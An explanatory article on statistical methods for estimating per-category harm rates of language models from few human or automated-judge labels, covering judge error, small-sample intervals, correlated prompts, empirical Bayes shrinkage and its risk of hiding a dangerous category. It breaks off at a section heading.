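# Estimating harm rates for many categories from few labels: shrinkage and automated judges in safety evaluation

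## Why harm rates for single categories are hard to measure

Before a company releases a large language model, its staff test how often the model produces harmful output. They send it prompts and check each response against a written policy. They usually report the results separately for each category of harm, such as self-harm or fraud. A single overall rate would be much easier to measure, but it would hide the differences between categories that most readers want to know about. A model that refuses nearly every request about weapons, for example, may still help with fraud.

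Measuring harm rates by category leaves less data for each estimate. Five thousand responses divided evenly among three hundred categories give only about 17 per category. The most trustworthy verdicts also come from people who know the policy, whose reviews are slow and expensive, so evaluators may have only a few dozen such verdicts per category, or fewer.

### A rate belongs to a population

A category's harm rate is the share of responses, in a stated population from that category, that a human applying the written policy would call harmful. Kaur (2026) points out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a preprint from a security vendor's research lab, that a measured rate depends on the model, how evaluators elicit responses, the scoring rule, the threat model (who is assumed to be attacking, and how) and the sampling. The rate can therefore change even when the model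 stays the same.

A category's measured harm rate can depend heavily on which population of prompts is sampled. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, gives OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.4 on two populations. On "challenging prompts", which are real user prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave, 16.9% of responses in the violence category were unsafe, against 6.7% for sexual content. In ordinary ChatGPT traffic after release, the rates were 13.7 per 100,000 responses for violence and 110.2 per 100,000 for sexual content. Violence was therefore more than twice as common as sexual content on the challenging prompts but about eight times rarer in the traffic. No single factor converts one set of rates into the other, because the challenging prompts inflate violence by a factor of about 1,200 and sexual content by about 60. For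 non-violent wrongdoing, the challenging prompts gave a rate of 0.0%, while the traffic contained 11.4 cases per 100,000.

(Two caveats. A language model graded the traffic, not people, and the traffic left out business accounts, among other things.)

Harm rates measured on hard prompts and on ordinary use are both useful. Hard prompts are good for stress-testing, but OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) explains that evaluators choose them with particular failures in mind. The resulting percentages therefore do not carry over to ordinary use, and a harm rate means little unless the report states which population it was measured on.

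### Sampling error and judge error

Once the population is defined, people can label a sample of $n$ responses from a category. If they find $k$ harmful responses, the direct estimate of the harm rate is $k/n$, which uses only that category's own labels. Sampling error is the error that comes from labeling only some of the responses. Another sample of $n$ responses from the same population could give a different count.

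Evaluators can save human time by using an automated judge, a language model or classifier that marks responses as harmful or not harmful. The share of responses it marks as harmful is called the flag rate. Judge error comes from the judge's wrong verdicts. A verdict counts as wrong if it differs from the human label, which is the human verdict on the same response, although people also disagree with one another.

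Two numbers describe how a judge goes wrong. Sensitivity is the share of truly harmful responses that the judge flags. Specificity is the share of truly harmless responses that the judge leaves unflagged. Here are 1,000 invented responses with an invented judge:

| | Harmful (human label) | Harmless (human label) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flags | 40 | 57 | 97 |
| Judge does not flag | 10 | 893 | 903 |
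| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The sensitivity is 40/50, or 80%, and the specificity is 893/950, or 94%. Neither looks terrible. But harmless responses outnumber harmful ones by 19 to 1, so the false alarms (57) swamp the misses (10), and the flag rate comes to 9.7% where the harm rate is 5%. For a harm rate $p$ the general relation is

$$\text{flag rate} = \text{sensitivity} \times p + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - p).$$

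With the same judge, a category with a true rate of 1% would have a flag rate of 6.7%, and a category with a true rate of 25% would have a flag rate of 24.5%. The second figure is nearly right only because misses and false alarms happen to cancel at about that level. So evaluators cannot correct flag rates by subtracting the same amount from every category.

Collecting more responses reduces sampling error but not judge error. With 100,000 responses, this judge's flag rate would be within about 0.2 percentage points of 9.7%, which is still not the true harm rate. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated researchers who run significance tests directly on a judge's verdicts. For yes-or-no verdicts, better agreement between the judge and humans made false findings rarer but did not eliminate them. Evaluators can correct for a judge's errors with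 a labelled sample, a small set of responses that have both a human label and a judge verdict, but the correction then has the sampling error of that small set.

### Intervals for small counts

The usual measure of sampling error for a share is the binomial standard error,

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{\hat p\,(1-\hat p)}{n}}, \qquad \hat p = \frac{k}{n},$$

which estimates how much $\hat p$ would typically vary over repeated samples of $n$ independent responses. For 10 harmful responses out of 40, $\hat p$ is 0.25 and the standard error is 0.068. The textbook 95% interval, $\hat p \pm 1.96 \times SE$, then runs from 11.6% to 38.4%. That is wide, and halving it would take about four times as many labels.

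This interval relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent observations roughly follows a bell-shaped normal distribution. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows how the interval fails when there are few observations. If none of 40 responses is harmful ($k = 0$), the standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to the single point 0%, as though 40 responses had proved that harm never occurs. If 1 of the 40 is harmful, the interval runs from −2.3% to 7.3%, even though a harm rate can't be negative.

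These faults reduce the interval's coverage, which is how often an interval computed by a given method contains the true value over repeated samples. Bowyer and colleagues simulated evaluations with true rates drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. At $n = 100$, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time. Coverage is much lower when the true rate is near zero, as many harm rates are. If the true rate is 2%, a sample of 40 contains no harmful responses about 45% of the time ($0.98^{40}$), and every such sample gives an interval from 0 to 0, which excludes the true rate. Coverage is then about 55%, rather than the nominal 95%.

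The Wilson interval fixes most of this with a small change. It contains every rate $p$ for which the observed $\hat p$ lies within 1.96 standard errors of $p$, with the standard error computed from $p$ itself instead of from $\hat p$. Solving for $p$ gives, with $z = 1.96$,

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}.$$

When the true rate is 2% and there are 40 responses, the Wilson interval has about 95% coverage. The exact (Clopper–Pearson) interval uses the binomial probabilities directly and never falls below 95% coverage, but it is usually wider than it needs to be. For 10 harmful responses out of 40, the Wilson interval is 14.2% to 40.2% and the exact interval is 12.7% to 41.2%.

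Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian interval. Arawjo also recommends Wilson for yes-or-no results, based on simulations with 15 to 100 observations, and advises against the bootstrap, which builds intervals by resampling the data. If all 40 responses in a sample are harmless, every resample is harmless too, so the bootstrap gives a harm rate of zero with an interval of zero width.

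Zero deserves its own calculation, since it is the count most likely to reassure people who should not be reassured. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of seeing $n$ harmless responses and nothing else is $(1-p)^n$. Setting that chance to 5% for $n = 40$ gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/40} \approx 0.072.$$

If none of 40 responses is harmful, the true harm rate could still be as high as about 7.2%, at one-sided 95% confidence. Dividing 3 by the number of responses gives nearly the same limit. The upper end of a two-sided 95% interval is higher, at 8.8%, because it leaves only 2.5% on that side. Kaur, building on a 1983 result by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, calculates that ruling out a rate of 1% at one-sided 95% confidence takes 299 responses with none harmful.

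### When 40 responses are worth 16

The analysis so far assumes that responses are independent. But evaluators often collect several answers to the same prompt, because a language model's answers vary from run to run and extra answers are easy to collect. These answers are not independent, since a prompt that has produced one harmful answer is more likely to produce another.

Take an invented case with 10 prompts, 4 answers to each, and a correlation of 0.5 between the verdicts on any two answers to the same prompt. Write $\sigma^2$ for the variance of a single verdict. The average of 40 independent verdicts would have variance $\sigma^2/40$, or $0.025\sigma^2$. The correlation adds to that. Each prompt has $4 \times 3 = 12$ ordered pairs of answers, which makes 120 pairs in all, and each pair contributes a covariance of $0.5\sigma^2$. Dividing the sum by $40^2$ gives another $0.0375\sigma^2$.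 The total is $0.0625\sigma^2$, or $\sigma^2/16$, so the 40 answers are worth about 16 independent ones. With $m$ answers per prompt and correlation $\rho$,

$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}.$$

If all 40 answers were harmless, the upper limit should be about 17%, as for 0 out of 16, rather than the 7.2% for 0 out of 40. The same sum over pairs appears in the clustered standard error that Bowyer and colleagues discuss, but they find that normal intervals based on it also contain the true value too rarely when samples are small.

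The discount applies only when the 10 prompts represent a larger pool. If no other prompts matter, repeated answers to those 10 are the right data to collect.

Prompts with different wording can also be near-copies. In *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2026) converted benchmark prompts into embeddings, lists of numbers that are close together when texts have similar meanings, and found clusters even within single categories. Their hierarchical model groups similar prompts, gives each group one shared success probability and infers the number of groups from the data. On four sets of attack prompts, the usual practice of treating every prompt as independent overstated the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. The two models under attack had only 2.8 billion parameters, so the exact factors may not carry over to current systems,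 but the similarity between prompts does not depend on which model answers them.

On one attack set, the corrected interval for one model was unexpectedly narrower than the naive one (24% to 28%, compared with 22% to 40%). This seems to be because the corrected interval describes the average over the groups that the method found, with no allowance for groups missing from the benchmark. An evaluator who wants to generalise to new kinds of prompt should not read the narrower interval as a gain in precision.

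### How thin the data gets

Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2024) took the 314 categories in *AIR-BENCH 2024* from 8 government regulations and 16 company policies. The benchmark has 5,694 prompts, or about 18 per category. The effective number is smaller, because the team started from 1,873 base prompts, about 6 per category, and produced the rest by rewording them in uncommon dialects or adding appeals to authority.

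The benchmark measures refusal, which is not quite the same as harm, but the arithmetic is the same for any yes-or-no outcome. Even if a category had no bad responses, its true rate could plausibly be as high as 15% if all 18 prompts counted as independent, or 39% if only the 6 base prompts did.

Merging categories makes estimates more precise, but it averages away the differences that the fine categories are meant to reveal. AIR-Bench also has a coarser level with 45 categories, which would give about 127 prompts each. One of these categories includes both suicide and cutting, though Zeng and colleagues found that models generally refused requests about cutting less often than requests about suicide.

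### Eight invented categories

In an invented example, evaluators have a large pool of one model's responses to red-team prompts, which people write to provoke harmful output. In each of eight categories, the evaluators draw 40 responses at random, each from a different, unrelated prompt, and people label them.

| Category | Harmful out of 40 | Direct estimate | Normal 95% interval | Wilson 95% interval |
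|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0% | 0% to 0% | 0% to 8.8% |
| B | 1 | 2.5% | −2.3% to 7.3% | 0.4% to 12.9% |
| C | 1 | 2.5% | −2.3% to 7.3% | 0.4% to 12.9% |
| D | 2 | 5% | −1.8% to 11.8% | 1.4% to 16.5% |
| E | 2 | 5% | −1.8% to 11.8% | 1.4% to 16.5% |
| F | 3 | 7.5% | −0.7% to 15.7% | 2.6% to 19.9% |
| G | 5 | 12.5% | 2.3% to 22.7% | 5.5% to 26.1% |
| H | 10 | 25% | 11.6% to 38.4% | 14.2% to 40.2% |

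People labeled 24 of the 320 responses harmful, or 7.5%. The Wilson intervals for categories A to G all contain 7.5%. Their true rates may differ, but 40 labels per category are too few to tell them apart with any confidence. Only category H's interval excludes 7.5%, and H's rate is also the one that would be reported in a headline.

That number is probably too high. A category comes top of the list partly because its true rate is high and partly because chance pushed its count up, and picking the top category picks out both. Suppose that all eight categories had the same true rate of 7.5%. Each would then average 3 harmful responses out of 40, but the highest of the eight counts would average about 5.5, or 13.8%, nearly double the true rate of every category on the list. Unequal rates do not remove the effect. The truly worst category's estimate already averages its own true rate, and on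 the occasions when some other category overtakes it, the maximum only goes up. In symbols,

$$E\big[\max_i \hat p_i\big] \ge \max_i p_i.$$

Luck alone is a poor explanation for H's high count. If all eight categories had a true rate of 7.5%, at least one would reach a count of 10 or more in only about 1 evaluation in 200, so H very likely does have a higher rate than most of the others. It is harder to tell how close H's true rate is to 25%. If it were far above the rest, H would come top nearly every time and the upward bias would almost vanish. The bias is worst when many categories have similar rates, and evaluators do not know beforehand whether the rates are similar or one is far above the rest.

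The risk of mistaking chance for a real difference also grows with the number of categories. Consider a hypothetical benchmark the size of AIR-Bench, with 314 categories, 18 independent responses in each, and a true harm rate of 5% in every category. In about 97% of evaluations, at least one category would show 4 or more harmful responses, a rate of 22% or higher, while around 125 categories would show none. A ranking of these results would make some categories look dangerous and others safe, even though their true rates are the same.

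Labelling a fresh sample in category H would give an unbiased estimate, because the new responses weren't used to rank H first. Doing this for dozens of categories would take many more labels. Shrinkage needs no new labels. It moves each noisy direct estimate towards a value learned from the other categories.

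## How shrinkage moves noisy rates towards a common value

A shrunken estimate is a weighted average of a category's direct estimate and the common value. The weight is hard to choose because too much weight on the direct estimate leaves the noise in, and too little hides real differences between categories. Statisticians call this partial pooling because it lies between using one shared rate for all categories and estimating each one separately.

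### The weight on a category's own data

Write $p_i$ for the true harm rate of category $i$ and $\hat p_i$ for its direct estimate. The direct estimate is the true rate plus sampling noise,

$$\hat p_i = p_i + e_i,$$

where the noise $e_i$ averages zero and has variance $v$, the square of the standard error. The true rates themselves vary around a mean $m$ with variance $\tau^2$. This is the between-category variance, which measures how much the true rates differ once sampling noise is out of the way. In the normal version of the model, both the noise and the true rates follow bell curves.

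Now take the weighted average $w\hat p_i + (1-w)m$. Subtracting $p_i$ gives its error:

$$w\,e_i - (1-w)(p_i - m).$$

The first term is the noise that gets through, and the second is the bias from pulling the estimate towards the mean. The two are independent, so the expected squared error is $w^2 v + (1-w)^2\tau^2$. Setting its derivative with respect to $w$ to zero gives the best weight,

$$w = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + v}.$$

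If the true rates vary as much as the noise, the weight is one half. As the number of labels grows, $v$ falls and the category's own data get more weight.

At the best weight, the expected squared error is $wv$, compared with $v$ for the direct estimate. A weight of 0.75 therefore removes a quarter of the error, and a weight of 0.2 removes four-fifths. Shrinkage helps most when the categories have similar true rates and little data. This algebra doesn't require normal distributions, but if the distributions are normal, the shrinkage formula also gives the Bayesian posterior mean, the average of the plausible true rates given the data.

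An evaluator doesn't know $m$ or $\tau^2$, so empirical Bayes estimates both from the full set of categories. The estimate of $m$ is the average of the direct estimates. The variance of the direct estimates is on average $\tau^2 + v$, because noise adds to the spread of the true rates, so subtracting $v$ gives an estimate of $\tau^2$. If the result is negative, the evaluator sets it to zero, and the estimate for every category is then the common mean.

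Shrinking every category towards the same mean treats the categories as exchangeable, meaning that nothing known beforehand tells their rates apart.

### What James and Stein proved

The two-layer model assumes that the true rates come from a distribution. James and Stein (1961), in *Estimation with Quadratic Loss*, proved that shrinkage can beat direct estimates without that assumption. If there are at least three means to estimate, and the observations are independent and normal with the same known variance, their estimator has a smaller expected sum of squared errors over all the means than the direct estimates, whatever the true means are. With only one or two means, no estimator can improve on the direct estimates in this way.

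Take units in which the noise variance is 1, and shrink $N$ observations $z_i$ towards zero. The estimator is

$$\hat\mu_i = \left(1 - \frac{N-2}{S}\right) z_i, \qquad S = \sum_i z_i^2.$$

Efron's chapter *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator* explains where the fraction $(N-2)/S$ comes from. If the true means follow a normal distribution around zero with variance $\tau^2$, the ideal weight on the central value is $1/(\tau^2+1)$, and $(N-2)/S$ is an unbiased estimate of it. So the formula is the Bayesian one with an estimate in place of the unknown weight. Estimating the weight adds fairly little error. With 10 means and $\tau^2 = 1$, the expected total error is 20% higher than it would be if $\tau^2$ were known.

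For any fixed set of true means, the expected total error works out as

$$N - E\left[\frac{(N-2)^2}{S}\right],$$

whereas the direct estimates have an expected total of exactly $N$. The subtracted term is always positive when $N$ is at least 3, which proves the theorem. If all the true means sit at the point towards which the estimator shrinks, the total falls to 2. As they move far away from it, $S$ grows and the gain fades towards nothing. Evaluators will usually prefer to shrink towards the average of the estimates, because they have no natural fixed point. In that version $N-3$ replaces $N-2$, and the theorem needs at least four means.

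The guarantee covers only the total error across categories. Shrinkage may make the estimate for a particular category worse, especially if its true rate is far from the others. The total also counts an error of two percentage points the same in every category, although a safety team may care far more about that error in self-harm than in spam.

### Eighteen baseball players

The theorem guarantees a gain, but the gain may be small. In *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, Efron and Morris (1975) set out to show that it can be large in practice. They took 18 major-league baseball players who each had 45 at-bats (turns at batting that count towards the average) early in the 1970 season. They predicted each player's batting average, his hits divided by his at-bats, over the rest of the season.

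Efron and Morris first transformed the averages so that all had nearly the same variance. On that scale, shrinking the players' early averages reduced their total squared prediction error from 17.56 to 5.01, a factor of 3.5. The shrunken average was the better prediction for 15 of the 18 players. A player's own record got a weight of only 0.209, because luck strongly affects an average over 45 at-bats and professional players don't differ much in ability.

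Clemente had the highest early average, .400. Shrinkage cut it to .290, and he hit .346 for the rest of the season, so the early average was too high by about as much as the shrunken estimate was too low. Efron and Morris had included him to test the method on an unusually good hitter. But they say they chose their examples because they expected shrinkage to do well, so the factor of 3.5 is a poor guide to what a safety evaluation would gain.

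### A model for counts

Batting averages suit the normal model better than harm rates do. The transformation Efron and Morris used keeps the variance nearly constant for true averages between 0.15 and 0.85, and most harm rates lie below that range. Evaluators could skip the transformation and estimate each category's sampling variance as $\hat p(1-\hat p)/n$, but a category with no harmful responses would then have an estimated variance of zero, so its observed rate would get a weight of 1 and its estimate would stay at 0%.

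The beta-binomial model works with the counts directly. Given a true rate $p_i$, the number of harmful responses $k_i$ out of $n_i$ follows the binomial distribution. The true rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves on the range from 0 to 1. Two numbers describe it here: its mean $m$ and a size $M$, which is large when the true rates lie close together. Combining the two distributions gives the shrunken estimate

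$$\frac{k_i + mM}{n_i + M} = \frac{n_i}{n_i+M}\,\hat p_i + \frac{M}{n_i+M}\,m.$$

The left-hand side is the share of harmful responses that the evaluator would get after adding $M$ imaginary responses to the category, of which $mM$ are harmful. The prior distribution therefore carries as much weight as $M$ observed responses.

We can estimate $m$ and $M$ by matching moments, which means choosing the values that reproduce the observed mean and variance. The eight invented categories, with 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 5 and 10 harmful responses out of 40, are enough to illustrate this.

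The mean rate is $m = 24/320 = 7.5\%$, or 3 harmful responses per category. The squared deviations of the eight counts from 3 add up to 72. Dividing by 7 (one less than the number of categories) and then by $40^2$ gives a variance between the direct estimates of 0.00643.

If all eight true rates were 7.5%, sampling noise alone would produce a variance of $0.075 \times 0.925/40 = 0.00173$. The observed variance is 3.71 times as large. Under the beta-binomial model, that ratio should be

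$$1 + \frac{n-1}{M+1}.$$

This has the same form as the earlier correction for repeated answers to one prompt. Two responses from the same category share a true rate, so their correlation is $1/(M+1)$. Solving $3.71 = 1 + 39/(M+1)$ gives $M + 1 \approx 14.4$, so the prior has the same weight as about 13.4 responses, of which about 1 is harmful.

The weight on a category's own data is then $40/(40+13.4) \approx 0.75$. Category A, with 0 out of 40, moves to

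$$0.75 \times 0\% + 0.25 \times 7.5\% \approx 1.9\%,$$

and category H, with 10 out of 40, moves to

$$0.75 \times 25\% + 0.25 \times 7.5\% \approx 20.6\%.$$

| Category | Harmful out of 40 | Direct estimate | Shrunken estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0% | 1.9% |
| B, C | 1 | 2.5% | 3.8% |
| D, E | 2 | 5% | 5.6% |
| F | 3 | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| G | 5 | 12.5% | 11.2% |
| H | 10 | 25% | 20.6% |

Shrinkage keeps the categories in the same order because all eight have the same number of labels, but category A's estimate is no longer exactly zero. If the true rates follow the fitted beta distribution, H's estimate needs no further correction for being the highest, because the calculation already accounts for how often luck produces a count as high as 10.

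The fitted between-category variance is $m(1-m)/(M+1) \approx 0.0048$, so the true rates have a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points. Using the shortcut $\hat p(1-\hat p)/n$ for the sampling variance would weight the categories badly. A's observed rate of zero would get full weight because its shortcut variance is also zero. H has the most alarming count in the table, but its shortcut variance is 0.0047, so its observed rate would get a weight of only 0.51, giving an estimate of 16.4%.

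Categories with more labels get larger weights. With $M = 13.4$, the weight is 0.43 for a category with 10 labels and 0.94 for one with 200. These unequal weights can change the ranking. Efron and Morris give an example from a study of toxoplasmosis, a parasitic infection, in 36 cities in El Salvador. The highest observed rate was 29% above what the residents' ages would predict, but its standard error was 30 points, and shrinkage reduced the estimate to 3.5%. The estimate for the next city had a standard error of 4 points and only fell from 21% to 19%, so that city ranked higher after shrinkage.

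### Shrinking towards a prediction

Shrinking every rate towards a common mean is crude when evaluators already know something about the categories, such as how often the previous version of the model failed in each one or which ones the developer focused on in safety training. The categories are then no longer exchangeable, and a regression on this information gives each category its own target.

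Fay and Herriot introduced this approach in 1979 to estimate incomes in small places from census data. Fuglstad, Li and Wakefield (2021), in *The Two Cultures for Prevalence Mapping*, describe the model in its general form:

$$\hat p_i = p_i + e_i, \qquad p_i = \alpha + x_i^{\mathsf T}\beta + \delta_i.$$

Here $x_i$ holds the known facts about category $i$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are regression coefficients fitted to all the categories, and $\delta_i$ is the part of the true rate that those facts don't explain. The weight formula stays the same, but $\tau^2$ is now the variance of $\delta_i$, and the estimate moves towards the regression's prediction. Each category can also have its own sampling variance. A United States government programme uses the model to estimate poverty in individual counties.

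Suppose that a regression on the previous model's harm rates predicts 20% for category H and leaves an unexplained variance of 0.002. At a rate of 20%, the sampling variance for 40 labels is $0.2 \times 0.8/40 = 0.004$. H's own labels get a weight of $0.002/0.006$, or one third, and the estimate becomes $20\% + \tfrac{1}{3} \times 5\% \approx 21.7\%$. This is closer to the observed 25% than the earlier estimate, even though H's own labels have much less weight, because the regression's prediction is a better target.

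A straight-line regression can predict a negative harm rate. For proportions, Fuglstad and colleagues describe a version that replaces each rate with its logit, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which can take any value. But the logit of 0% is minus infinity, so this version needs some adjustment to handle category A, whose direct estimate is 0%. They also describe an alternative that leaves the direct estimates unchanged and uses the logit only in the regression for the true rates, which avoids this problem.

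### An early application to language models

In *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations*, Fogliato, Patil and colleagues (2024) used empirical Bayes to estimate language models' accuracy on separate topics. Like a harm rate, accuracy on a topic is a proportion estimated from few yes-or-no results. The team ran four small open models (2 to 7 billion parameters) on a dozen multiple-choice datasets and a few text-generation tasks. Each analysis had between 40 and more than 200 subgroups. Most were topics or tasks that came with the dataset. Where a dataset had none, they grouped questions by the similarity of their text.

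They compared the direct estimate, a pure regression prediction, and an empirical Bayes combination of the two. The regression used the models' confidence scores, the text of the questions, and indicators for each model and task. The combination used the Fay–Herriot model's weight formula but a more flexible regression (boosted decision trees). To avoid judging the regression on data it had already seen, they fitted it on one half of the sample, computed the estimates for the other half, and then swapped the halves.

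For each dataset, they drew a small sample 1,000 times and compared the estimates with the accuracy on the full dataset. On the multiple-choice questions, empirical Bayes had a mean squared error that was on average about 30% lower than the direct estimate's and 20% lower than the regression's. The regression became unreliable as samples grew. In a version of the experiment with equal sample sizes, its median error relative to the direct estimate rose from 0.90 with 10 questions per subgroup to 1.52 with 50. For empirical Bayes, the ratio only rose from 0.81 to 0.86.

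These gains are modest beside the baseball result, and empirical Bayes was not always more accurate than the direct estimate. On the text-generation part of BIG-bench, a large collection of varied tasks, the mean squared error was 0.0016 for empirical Bayes, 0.0010 for the direct estimate and 0.0195 for the regression. Empirical Bayes gave the regression enough weight to lose some accuracy.

When Fogliato and colleagues removed groups of inputs from the regression one at a time, they found that the model indicators and confidence scores mattered most, while the text of the questions hardly mattered. In effect, the method mostly pulled each model's topic scores towards that model's overall level. Evaluators who test one model on dozens of harm categories could do much the same by pulling each category's rate towards a common mean. But the study measured accuracy, and harm rates are often much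 closer to zero, where the normal approximation behind these estimates is least reliable.

### Intervals when the prior is itself a guess

The fitted beta distribution also gives an interval for each category. After 10 harmful responses out of 40, the plausible rates for H follow a beta distribution with a central 95% range of about 11% to 32%, compared with a Wilson interval of 14.2% to 40.2%. The new interval is narrower because it also uses data from the other categories, but it is somewhat too narrow because the calculation treats $m$ and $M$ as known when they are estimated from eight noisy numbers.

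For the normal model, Efron's chapter gives an approximate correction. It assumes that the central value is known and that $N$ other categories supply the estimate of $\tau^2$. In units of the sampling variance, the usual formula gives a posterior variance of $w$. The corrected variance is

$$w + \frac{2}{N-2}\,\big[z(1-w)\big]^2,$$

where $z$ is the distance of the direct estimate from the central value, in standard errors. For values like those in the baseball data ($N = 17$ and $w = 0.21$), a player two standard errors from the centre needs an interval about 61% longer than the uncorrected one. A player exactly at the centre needs no correction. So the uncorrected intervals are most overconfident about the categories that stand out, which are the ones people will look at first.

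The eight categories leave $M$, and so the amount of shrinkage, very uncertain. With the mean held at 7.5%, the eight counts are most probable at about $M = 20$, and nearly as probable at 13.4, the value from matching moments. They are about a seventh as probable at $M = 5$ as at 20, and about a quarter as probable at $M = 100$, so neither value can be ruled out. Yet H's shrunken estimate would be 23.1% with $M = 5$ and 12.5% with $M = 100$.

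A full Bayesian fit deals with this by giving $m$ and $M$ prior distributions and averaging over their plausible values. As a simple example, suppose that $M$ can only be 5, 20 or 100, with equal prior probability, and keep $m$ at 7.5%. The counts change those probabilities to 11%, 72% and 17%. Averaging H's estimate over the three values gives 18.5%. The posterior variance of H's rate is the average of the three separate variances plus the variance among the three estimates. This gives a standard deviation of 5.7 percentage points, compared with 5.0 when $M$ is fixed at 20.

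In practice, software does this for a continuous range of values and lets $m$ vary as well. This requires choosing extra prior distributions, and with eight categories that choice can noticeably change the results. Fuglstad and colleagues note that researchers who estimate rates for small areas have often preferred empirical Bayes, partly because it avoids this choice.

Extra priors don't help if the shape of the distribution is wrong, for instance if most true rates cluster together and one lies far out. Fogliato and colleagues used intervals that Armstrong, Kolesár and Plagborg-Møller developed in 2022 for this situation. These intervals don't require the true rates to follow a normal distribution around their targets. They only need $\tau^2$ to be the correct average squared distance from them. The interval has the form

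$$\text{shrunken estimate} \pm c \times w\sqrt{v}.$$

The quantity $w\sqrt v$ is the standard error of the shrunken estimate. The multiplier $c$ replaces the usual 1.96 to allow for the bias that shrinkage introduces. The squared bias divided by the squared standard error averages $v/\tau^2$ over the categories, so $c$ depends on this ratio. It also depends on the kurtosis, a measure of how much the largest deviations dominate the rest.

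Estimating kurtosis requires many categories because the estimate uses the fourth powers of the deviations. In the eight-category example, H alone accounts for 95% of the sum of those fourth powers, so the estimate would mostly reflect H.

In the experiments by Fogliato and colleagues, the robust intervals were on average 20% narrower than those for the direct estimates. Their coverage was mostly above 90%, a little short of the nominal 95%. But their guarantee is weaker than that of ordinary 95% intervals, which are designed to have 95% coverage in each category, because it applies only to the average coverage across categories. With eight categories, the average would still be 95% if seven of the intervals always contained the true rate and the eighth contained it only 60% of the time.

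## When shrinkage hides a dangerous category

Shrinkage lowered the estimate for category H from 25% to 20.6%. This is a useful correction if luck inflated H's count, but if H's true rate is 25%, shrinkage has made the worst category look safer than it is.

The case for shrinkage assumes that evaluators want the smallest total squared error across all categories, that overstating a rate is as bad as understating it by the same amount, that the categories are exchangeable, and that the data give a good estimate of the between-category variance. Safety teams often have reason to reject the first two assumptions. The last two are about the categories themselves, and eight categories are too few to show whether they hold.

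### One bad estimate inside a good total

Efron's chapter, *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator*, includes a simulation with ten true means. Nine lie between −0.81 and 1.89, the tenth is 4.00, and the noise variance is 1. Over 1,000 runs, shrinkage improved the estimates of the first nine means and cut the total squared error from 10.12 to 8.13. But it raised the average squared error for the tenth from 1.08 to 2.04. Efron calls this kind of harm to unusual cases the "tyranny of the majority".

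A rough calculation shows how bad it can get. Put $N-1$ true means exactly at the point towards which the estimator shrinks, and one at a distance of $\mu$ standard errors. The sum of squares $S$ is then about $N+\mu^2$, so the James–Stein formula pulls the outlier in by about

$$\frac{(N-2)\,\mu}{N+\mu^2}.$$

This bias is largest at $\mu=\sqrt N$, where its square is close to $N/4$. The direct estimate has an expected squared error of 1, so with 40 categories, shrinkage could make the expected squared error for one of them about ten times as large. A more extreme outlier has a smaller bias because it increases $S$, which weakens the shrinkage. The worst case is a moderate outlier among many ordinary categories, which is roughly the pattern a model with a single weak spot would produce.

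In the early 1970s, Efron and Morris proposed compromises between the shrunken and direct estimates to limit this damage. Their limited-translation estimator uses the shrunken estimate but never moves more than a fixed number of standard errors from the direct one. For the baseball data, they set the limit at 0.68 standard errors. This reduced the largest possible expected squared error for any one player from 4.60 to 1.52 (in units of the sampling variance) and kept 80% of the theoretical savings from shrinkage. Clemente's estimate rose from .290 to .351, close to the .346 he went on to hit.

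The limit also reduces shrinkage for players whose early averages are extreme only by chance. Munson had an early average of .178 and hit .316 over the rest of the season. Shrinkage correctly raised his estimate to .244, but the limit held it at .218. This increased his error, which was the largest of the 18 players.

Limiting shrinkage to one standard error, on the transformed scale that Efron and Morris used for batting averages, would keep the estimate for category H at or above 18.5%, whatever prior the evaluators fitted. They could limit only downward moves, since those hide danger, but the published rates would then be too high on average. *Multivariate Estimation of Poisson Parameters* (Stoltenberg and Hjort, 2019) derives shrinkage estimators for counts. Evaluators can also tune these estimators to stay near the direct estimates. The paper's measure of error includes the error in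 the total count as well as in each rate.

A simpler safeguard is to publish each direct estimate, with its number of labels, beside the shrunken one. Readers can then see that 10 of H's 40 responses were harmful. But they can also quote whichever number suits them, and the highest direct estimate is the most likely to be inflated by luck.

### Which categories belong together

Exchangeability depends only on what the evaluators knew before the test, so it doesn't require the harm rates to be equal or even close. H's high count is not a reason to reject exchangeability, because the statistical model already uses that count. The evaluators would have had a reason to reject the assumption if they had known before the test that the developer's safety training left H out.

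They can use such knowledge by shrinking estimates within separate groups. Suppose, in the invented example, that safety training covered categories A, B, C and E but not D, F, G and H. The untrained group has a mean of 12.5%, and the same moment-matching calculation gives its prior the weight of about 20 responses. H's estimate becomes 20.9%, hardly different from before, while D's rises from 5.6% to 7.5%. In the trained group, the counts of 0, 1, 1 and 2 vary less than sampling noise alone would produce, so the estimated between-category variance is zero and all four categories get the group mean of 2.5%. This lowers E's estimate from 5.6%, even though E had the same count as D.

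That last result shows the drawback of small groups. Four categories are too few to estimate reliably how much rates vary within a group, so I would not trust an estimate of zero from them. Evaluators also need to choose the groups before they see the results. If they put H in its own group because its count was high, they get the direct estimate back, including any luck that raised the count.

The number of labels can also break exchangeability. Evaluators often collect more labels in the categories that worry them, so the sample size carries information about the harm rate. Gu and Koenker (*Invidious Comparisons*, 2020) note that the usual derivations with known but unequal sampling variances require the true values to be independent of those variances. If the heavily labelled categories do have higher harm rates, a common mean is too low for them and too high for the rest.

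### Refitting without category H

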